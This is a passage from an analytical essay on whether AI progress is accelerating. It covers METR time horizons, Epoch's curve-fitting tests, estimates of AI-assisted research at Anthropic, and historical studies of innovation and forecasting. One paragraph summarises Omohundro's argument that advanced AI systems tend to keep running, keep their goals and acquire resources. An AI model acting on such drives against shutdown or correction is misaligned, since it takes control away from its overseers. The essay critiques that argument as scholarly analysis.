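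### Hours as a measure of difficulty

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, uses human working time to compare unlike tasks. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, and take the average time of those who succeed. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50 per cent when *t* = *h*. This is again a logistic model, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

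Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability and one hour at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a β of about 0.5, and on the same curve the model would be 95 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three minutes. The horizon does not measure how long a model works, since a model may take minutes to finish a task that takes a person 14 hours, or run for a day and fail.

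Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another. But the unit does not show whether a doubling from one minute to two represents as much progress as a doubling from 8 hours to 16. Todd notes that many people expect long tasks to get easier for models once they have learned to plan and correct their mistakes. One reader replied that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years.

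*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people would affect the results. A consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the test. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, since METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people.

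METR has to keep adding harder tasks as models improve. In January it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). To connect the old horizons to the new, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. It left out the oldest models partly because they would have needed substantially different software to attempt the tasks.

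*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update in November, presents METR's evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Working time is a poor measure of that kind of failure, because a person who spends ten hours on a bad idea has not done a harder task than someone who finds a good one in an hour.

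### Whether reasoning models changed the slope

The fullest test for acceleration so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four metrics:

- Epoch's own index, extended back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built from several sets of problems with the two-parameter model;
- a similar index built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

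The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric, where *y* is the score and *t* the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant progress |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Line with a possible bend | One bend, if the data justify it | At most one change of slope |
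| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A constant percentage rise in the slope |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | An infinite score on a definite date |

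A flexible curve can always pass close to known points, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They first fitted each curve to the early data only (up to June 2024 for Epoch's index) and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added one observation at a time and repeated the test until they ran out of data. They also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and checked whether leaving out a few points changed which curve predicted best.

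Across three of the metrics together, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because WeirdML tightly limits attempts and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

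All three metrics that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on those subjects, and a computer can check the answers, as the training of reasoning models requires. The study is good evidence of acceleration in those subjects but provides little evidence either way about work that is harder to check. The winning curve also relies on some hindsight, because Epoch knew by 2026 to separate reasoning models from the rest, which a forecaster in early 2024 did not know to do.

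With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, and both lines are straight. We can also use its figures to convert the jump into years of past progress. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the other line would have been, a lead of nearly three years at the old rate. About three-quarters of that lead came from the steeper slope.

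### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On AECI, Anthropic's index, it seemed to represent about six months of progress in those two months, but outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's public scale found it roughly on trend. Todd at first thought these were separate measurements and suggested that they differed because Anthropic's index contained more programming. A reader pointed out that both came from the same Anthropic data. The outsiders had only changed the scale and added other companies' models to the chart.

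Mythos could be well ahead of Anthropic's own trend but on trend for the industry if Anthropic had been behind and caught up. How one judges the 1919 flight also depends on whether one compares the aeroplane with ships or with other aeroplanes.

Todd also reports that Anthropic set the scale incorrectly, giving the value 130 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. Epoch scores the second version at 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the error stretched a gap of 15.7 points to 20, and a model that belonged at 160 would appear at nearly 163. Comparisons with public scores would then be wrong, but the ratio between Anthropic's earlier and later slopes would not change, because stretching a scale multiplies both slopes by the same amount.

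That ratio had a different weakness, because it depended on where Anthropic chose to start the second of the two straight lines it fitted to its scores. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a rise in slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Starting it at Opus 4.6 gave a factor of 4.3, but that line covered only two months and depended almost entirely on Mythos, and one new point is not enough to tell a jump from a steeper slope.

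Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills at long tasks that would keep improving, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was a much larger model. A company cannot multiply its compute by five every two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

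### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate is that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The first range allows for noise in the scores under one method, and the second shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

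Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons from METR for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

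Epoch's public scores show how much a measured acceleration depends on the end points. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period instead ends in late July with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.4.

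METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If so, part of the 1.9 figure comes from a jump that the straight-line fit spread over a year.

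Readers cannot check most of the case. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe roughly what was missing. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That judgement relies partly on the removed evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

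The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its rate. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that the doubling of the industry's slope in 2024 was really a doubling for OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's slope also doubled once, about a year later, so its acceleration may have come from adopting the same training method.

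Both explanations predict the scores recorded so far, but they predict different scores for future models. A training method introduced late should produce a new straight line, while AI assistance that grows with each model should keep bending the line upwards. Nostalgebraist's account would be harder to maintain if progress in OpenAI's models also sped up a second time. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that its researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Better-chosen experiments could still have brought faster progress, but the growth in tool use is not evidence that they did.

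### A change in kind or only of slope

A doubled rate is a difference of degree, whatever caused it. AI assistance can speed up research by 1, 10 or 100 per cent, and 100 per cent is not a special threshold. The same acceleration can also be reported as twofold, threefold or tenfold, depending on what is measured. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's figure of a doubling in overall progress. AI helps researchers find better algorithms but does not supply more computing power, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments need labour and compute in equal measure, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's guess for October is ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers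 use up the easy ones.

Something closer to a change in kind would happen if the process sustained itself. Better models do more research, which leads to better models. In the simplest version of this loop, each gain of one point leads to further gains of *r* points, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.5, every point that people contribute becomes two, and progress runs at a steady double rate. When *r* is 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Crossing that threshold, as with the neutrons in a lump of uranium, would make a superficial but enormously important difference in kind. A loop half as strong as the threshold would double the rate, so METR's 1.9 does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

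The real loop is more complicated because its strength can change as models improve. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three links: how much research labour a better model supplies, how much extra labour helps when compute is limited, and how much the extra research improves models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. Progress also doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that a shortage of compute would cancel any gain in labour. Compute could still become the limit later, and Davidson considers the loop's outcome uncertain.

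Full automation of AI research is another possible threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This threshold is useful because it doesn't depend on any index. A laboratory could hold its compute fixed, let the models choose and run the experiments for three months while its researchers worked on something else, and see whether the next model was any better.

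## Judging by past cases

Few disputes about whether a technology has changed in kind can be settled by experiment, so people usually study older technologies whose outcome is known. They have to choose which cases to study, what counts as an event, how far back to trace its causes, and what to compare it with. Each choice can change the conclusion. For example, a historian who traces Alcock and Brown's flight back five years finds a government buying bombers, while one who goes back 120 years finds George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner who worked out, largely from curiosity, how a fixed wing could hold up a flying machine.

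In the 1960s two American agencies made these choices differently and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research, which aims to understand something rather than build it.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense wanted to know what its research money was buying. From 1965, teams of its own scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project Hindsight*, in 1969.

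Each team compared a new weapon with its predecessor and looked for science and technology that only the new one used. The team then traced each item back to an "event", meaning a new idea and the work of testing it. The teams had about three months per weapon and documented 710 events. The project's staff thought a longer search would have found two or three times as many.

About 91 per cent of the events were technological, such as designing a component or showing that a technique worked. Only 9 per cent were scientific, and nearly all of those came from research directed at a defence problem. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two events, and this was the most controversial figure.

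The teams also found that no single event explained why a new weapon was better. Most of the weapons relied on about 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945, each with a small effect. Sherwin and Isenson add in *Project Hindsight*, an article in *Science*, that only 10 per cent of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. A large improvement in a weapon can therefore consist of many small steps.

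Another finding shows how much depends on the choice of cases. The department had paid for more than 85 per cent of the new knowledge in the weapons, although it accounted for only about 60 per cent of the relevant research spending by government and industry. Every case was a piece of military equipment, where the department's own research was most likely to be useful, so its share would presumably have been lower if the cases had been twenty household appliances.

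### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study in response. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows the origins of five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, ceramic materials used in early computer memories;
- the video tape recorder;
- the contraceptive pill;
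- the electron microscope;
- matrix isolation, a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

The researchers had no cut-off date, and some of their tracings begin in the 1850s. The tracing for ferrites starts with the chemistry of crystals in 1895, covers work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism, and ends with the first computers to use ferrites in the early 1950s.

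About 70 per cent of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists did without an application in view. Another 20 per cent were research for a practical mission, and 10 per cent were development. The non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The foundation concluded that all five innovations had originated in non-mission research.

### How much the time window explains

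The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. Development of the Bullpup, an air-to-ground missile, began in 1954. A discovery that took 20 years to reach its designers would have dated from 1934, so the team would have left it out.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this. It described undirected research as immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and pointed out that the uses of Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations in these weapons would far outnumber the 710 events.

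The dates in TRACES make it possible to estimate how much difference a shorter window would have made. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Ten years before, the figures were 85 and 62 per cent. If all the development work came in the last ten years, every 100 events in TRACES divide up like this:

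| Period counted | Non-mission | Mission-oriented | Development | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 12 | 10 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 11 | 8 | 10 | 37% |

Choosing a shorter window, a decision that a reader could easily miss, cuts the apparent contribution of basic research by a third to a half. But 37 per cent is still far from 0.3 per cent, so something else must account for the rest of the difference.

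Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from what each used for comparison. A Hindsight team listed only the differences between a new missile and its predecessor, which left out Newton's laws because both missiles depend on them. The TRACES researchers didn't exclude knowledge that earlier devices also relied on. They also chose things that were new when they appeared, whereas most of the Hindsight weapons were improved versions of an existing type. Both results can be right, because Hindsight in effect measured what improves an existing kind of weapon, while TRACES measured what makes a new kind of device possible. People who explain the abilities of a new language model face the same choice between listing what has changed since last year's model and tracing decades of research on neural networks.

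The two studies also sorted events by different rules. Both counted every event equally, so the transistor counted no more than a modest improvement to a rocket nozzle, although it changed nearly every weapon on the list. Each agency got a result that supported its own budget. This is a reason to look closely at the choices that led to each result, though it doesn't make either result false.

Repeating one of the designs cannot settle the disagreement. Chait, Lyons and colleagues used the Hindsight approach again in 2004–2006 to study four American army weapons: the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. To separate the effect of the window from the effect of the cases, someone would have to trace both missiles and contraceptives by the same rules and report the results for several windows.

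### Inventions that others copy

Another approach is to define a breakthrough by what followed it instead of tracing causes. In 2005, Kristina Dahlin and Dean Behrens proposed that an invention is radical if it is novel (unlike earlier inventions), unique (unlike others of its own time) and imitated later. They tested this definition on American patents for tennis rackets. Patents cite earlier patents, so they could measure how much a patent's citations overlapped with those of earlier, contemporary and later patents. A radical invention's citations should overlap little with the first two groups and a lot with the third.

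The best-known racket of the period was the oversized Prince, which Howard Head patented in 1976. Its head was more than 50% larger than usual, and the extra width made the racket twist less when the ball hit it off centre. An examiner in 1976 could have checked whether anyone had made such a racket before or whether anyone else was making one then, but not whether other manufacturers would later copy it, as they did.

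Dahlin and Behrens use "radical" in a different sense from Adler. They measure a change of direction in a field, which may come from a new principle or from a difference of degree, such as a bigger racket head that others had not bothered to try.

Uniqueness is also a doubtful condition for judging a technology, as opposed to an inventor. Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar device the same day. That counts against giving Bell all the credit, but it doesn't affect how different a telephone is from a telegraph. Novelty and later imitation are enough to judge that difference.

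Bryan Kelly and colleagues used those two conditions in 2021, with the text of American patents since 1840. Their score for a patent is roughly

similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

so a high score means that the wording was unusual when the patent appeared and common afterwards. Rare words have to count for more than common ones, and this creates a trap. Nikola Tesla's patent for an electric motor in 1888 was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Thousands of later patents used it too, so a computer that judged rarity from the whole collection would treat the phrase as ordinary and miss what was new about Tesla's motor. Kelly and colleagues therefore judged each word by how rare it had been up to that time.

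Patent texts cover failures as well as famous successes, which is a great advantage over studies of 5 or 20 cases. But the method cannot detect inventions that their makers kept secret, and its results can come late. With a ten-year window for later patents, nobody could score an invention from 2026 until 2036. In 2026, only the half of the fraction that compares the invention with earlier patents would be known. Similarly, researchers could see in 2017 that the Transformer worked differently from earlier language networks, but they only learned several years later that nearly everyone would adopt it.

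### The disruption index

Citations between scientific papers support a similar measure. The disruption index starts with one paper and the earlier works it cites, then sorts later papers into three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the sources. Then

disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

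If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The highest score, 1, means the paper has completely replaced its sources. The lowest, −1, means everyone who uses the paper still uses its sources too.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index in 2023 to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations in the first five years. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scored −0.22 because it built on theorems that people went on citing. Chemists and physicists still use its method to calculate the behaviour of electrons, and Kohn won a Nobel Prize for his part in the work, so a low score does not mean that a paper was unimportant.

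"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" found that the average disruption score for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980. Many people took this as evidence that science was running out of big ideas, although the number of highly disruptive works had stayed fairly steady while the total number of works grew.

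Other researchers soon argued that the fall came largely from the records. Three problems matter most:

- A paper with no recorded sources has *j* = *k* = 0, so it scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst and colleagues found in 2024 that such entries were more common among older papers, often because the database had failed to record their references, and attributed the decline to them.
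- The patent data left out citations to patents granted before 1976. A patent from 1980 therefore seemed to have almost no sources. Macher, Rutzer and Weder calculated that this omission explained 88 per cent of the reported decline in patents.
- Lists of references have grown longer. If a later author has a 3 per cent chance of citing any given source, the chance of citing at least one is 26 per cent for a paper with 10 sources and 70 per cent for a paper with 40. Scores then fall even if papers are as original as ever.

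Park and colleagues replied that they still find a decline after excluding papers without recorded sources. They may be right about papers, but the case for a decline in patents looks weak to the extent that it depends on the missing citations. A 1976 cut-off distorted the patent results much as a 1945 cut-off distorted Hindsight's, although the 1976 cut-off came from the database and was not chosen.

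Measures of this kind can also rank a technology as more advanced merely because it came later. *Exploring assessment method of technological advancement based on literature cross-citation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares generations of mobile networks from 2G to 6G, and treats one as more advanced than another if its papers cite the other's more often than the reverse. The test is sensible for 4G and 3G, but a failed successor would also pass it, because later papers can cite earlier ones much more easily than earlier papers can cite later ones. The data, from August 2022, included more than 5,000 papers found by searching for 6G, when nobody had built a 6G network.

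### Famous predictions about AI

Past predictions are also cases, and they let us check directly whether a way of arguing works. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions about AI. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI research. The other four relied on quite different kinds of argument.

The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on expert judgement. Its organisers thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They knew as much about computers as anyone, but they were much too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues attribute failures like this partly to a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody at Dartmouth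 had tried to build an intelligent machine and seen how long it took.

They also looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from other people's, or from earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. This is strong evidence that the forecasters' expertise added little. It isn't evidence that human-level AI will always be far away, since a bad method can eventually produce a correct prediction.

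In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this leaves open almost everything a forecaster would want to know, because Searle assumes the man's answers are perfect. A sound philosophical argument can establish a difference in kind without implying any limit on what a machine can do.

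In 1999, Ray Kurzweil published forecasts for 2009 that drew heavily on trends in computing. He later judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct, but volunteers whom Armstrong recruited to mark them independently accepted only about half. Half is still respectable for specific claims about a decade ahead. The gap is mostly a reason to be wary when forecasters mark their own predictions, because they have a lot of room to decide what a loosely worded one meant.

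Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" used a simple model in which a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and obtains more resources. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently advanced systems should tend to do these things. Armstrong and colleagues thought this too confident as a claim about all advanced AI, but useful as a warning about many possible designs. They generally preferred models to bare expert judgement, because a critic can find the assumption that fails. The Dartmouth proposal gave critics little to examine except its writers' confidence.

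Five cases can help show how an argument can go wrong, but they cannot establish how often each type of argument succeeds, especially when the researchers chose them for being famous.

### Knowing how the story ended

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some readers nothing about how the war ended and gave each of the others one of four possible endings as the true one. All the readers then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the events described.

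Readers who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Readers falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those told no outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they were largely unable to.

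Historians of technology know how things turned out, so they can easily forget that someone in 1910 might reasonably have been watching the safety of airships instead of the range of aeroplanes.

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that explaining how things could have gone otherwise reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. A better remedy is to use what people wrote down before the outcome. Managers began work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Lance missile after assurances that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. The dates collected for Project Hindsight show that it wasn't. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the research and development events came after work on the missile had started. Without the dated records, someone looking back at the finished missile could easily suppose that its designers had only to assemble known parts.

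### Famous cases and forgotten ones

People remember inventions that succeeded, and a list of successes can make a useless sign look useful. Suppose experts dismissed 15 of 20 inventions that later became famous, and 900 of 1,000 that came to nothing. Then about 1.6 per cent of the dismissed inventions succeeded (15 of 915), compared with 4.8 per cent of the others (5 of 105). The dismissed inventions were less likely to succeed, but someone who knew only the famous cases could not tell this and might conclude that dismissal was a good sign.

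Hindsight chose to study only research that had ended up in working equipment, accepting that it would miss things. Even so, it often traced that equipment back to a failure. The Navaho was a long-range missile that never entered service, partly because ballistic missiles overtook it. Yet inertial guidance, computers small enough to fly and liquid-fuelled rocket engines all went back to work done for it. Sorting missiles into successes and failures would hide these contributions and make the Navaho look like a waste of money.

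The best way to answer the charge that cases were hand-picked is to choose them by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every patent in a class or every project an agency funded in a given year. Most of these cases will be dull and poorly documented. Where such a rule is impractical, a biased sample can still support a limit, such as the upper bound from the AI Impacts survey.

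### Whether any past case resembles advanced AI

The most sweeping objection is that we can learn nothing from history about a technology without precedent. People who hold this view can point to nuclear weapons. Nothing in the record of chemical explosives suggested a bomb thousands of times stronger for its weight, but measurements of atomic masses did, because they showed how much energy a nuclear reaction could release. So someone in the 1930s who wanted to know what was coming needed to study physics and could ignore the history of dynamite.

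This objection is right about cases where a good theory exists. But nobody has an equally good theory of what a much larger or differently trained AI model will be able to do, and a person who rejects all precedents may end up relying on an intuition that has been tested even less. The objection also depends on the assumption that the whole past case must match the new one, but usually only the part that explains the outcome must match.

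The first version of a new device is usually poor. The first laser, in 1960, had an enormous physical advantage over other sources of light but almost no immediate use. Theodore Maiman built it before his rivals did partly because he chose a design that was easy to get working, while they pursued more practical ones. The atomic bomb was an exception, because its makers needed a usable weapon quickly, and uranium and plutonium were too scarce to use on weak prototypes.

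The explanation matters more here than the number of cases on each side. AI developers can try out most ideas cheaply on small models, as Maiman could with lasers, so outsiders are more likely to see weak early versions and watch them improve. The largest training runs are more like the bomb, because they are expensive and the company wants a useful product at the end. If an ability appears only in those runs, the first version anyone sees may already be strong. Past cases cannot settle which of these will happen, but they give forecasters a reason to check whether small, cheap models already show a weak form of the ability.

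AI's ability to help improve itself is the feature people most often call unprecedented, but it has partial precedents. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which supplied fuel for more steam engines, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Those loops took decades and needed people at every stage. They are evidence that a technology can contribute to its own improvement without accelerating out of control. They are much weaker evidence about a loop in which machines do most of the work, because that loop would differ from them in how much human labour it uses.

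## Judging by projecting trends forward

No past technology did most of the research needed to improve itself, so many AI forecasters extend recent measurements rather than rely on historical cases. They have to choose a trend and a curve to fit to it. To predict a change in kind, they also have to say where on the curve something new becomes possible.

### Papers, performance and use

Some forecasters follow scientific research, because papers about an idea usually appear years before any product that uses it. Others project trends in a technology's performance or cost, or in the compute that goes into it. Others track how many people use it, how much investors spend on it and which jobs it changes.

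The earliest signs of a change should appear in research papers, but they are hard to pick out. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models. They searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for narrower ideas that few people worked on at first and many took up later. One such idea was having a language model look up documents before it answers. An idea qualified only if it kept growing and then, in 2024, rose at least 20 per cent above its earlier peak. The final list had 66 ideas.

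The researchers then asked seven AI systems to name these ideas from evidence available by the end of 2023. The best system scored 10.1 per cent on a measure that combines how many of its suggestions were right with how many of the listed ideas it found. That is a poor result, especially since the systems, unlike a forecaster in 2019, started with the topics that would become important. But the marking was strict. Seven of the 25 topics had no qualifying idea, so a system could lose marks for a sensible suggestion that the filters had excluded.

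Performance is easier to follow because someone usually records it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched 5,498 articles for *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* and found 25 reviewable studies that extended such trends. The most popular methods were growth curves and standard time-series statistics, and the field has not agreed on a best one. Tsai and colleagues note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

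The usual growth curve is S-shaped: it rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Early data say very little about where the ceiling is. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and at first nearly double each period, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other of 1,000:

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

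After three periods, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By the time the ceiling is visible in the data, the technology is already much of the way to it.

Sales and adoption usually come later still, but they show what people will pay for, which a benchmark score cannot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it can rise without any improvement in the model.

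### How past forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel review the list in 2002, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct overall, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in cost and performance in those two fields. In 2012 Carie Mullins compared several hundred forecasts made by different methods and found that those based on numerical trends came true more often than those based on opinion.

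The most careful test of predicting from trends alone is a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues. They took cost records for 62 technologies, hid the later years and compared how well six formulas predicted the hidden costs. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

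The two laws give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production grows as *e*^(*gt*) and cost is proportional to production^(−*w*), then cost falls as *e*^(−*gwt*), which is a fixed percentage each year. Their forecasts diverge when the growth rate of production changes. AI forecasters can likewise extend a trend against time or against compute, and the choice will matter if companies stop increasing their compute so quickly.

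These records mostly concern gradual progress. There is no record for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecast of its arrival has reached its target date yet. Expert opinion on the date has been unstable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Rewording the question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

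Forecasters can still check the predictions they make along the way. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75 per cent using data up to July 2026.

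That is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They also had to choose whether to weight each prediction or each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent in the original count. With numerical predictions, readers can at least see how much such a choice matters.

Predicted jumps have also not happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but they did not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and roughly 210 over the longer record. Progress had sped up by about half without any very large jump.

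### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use

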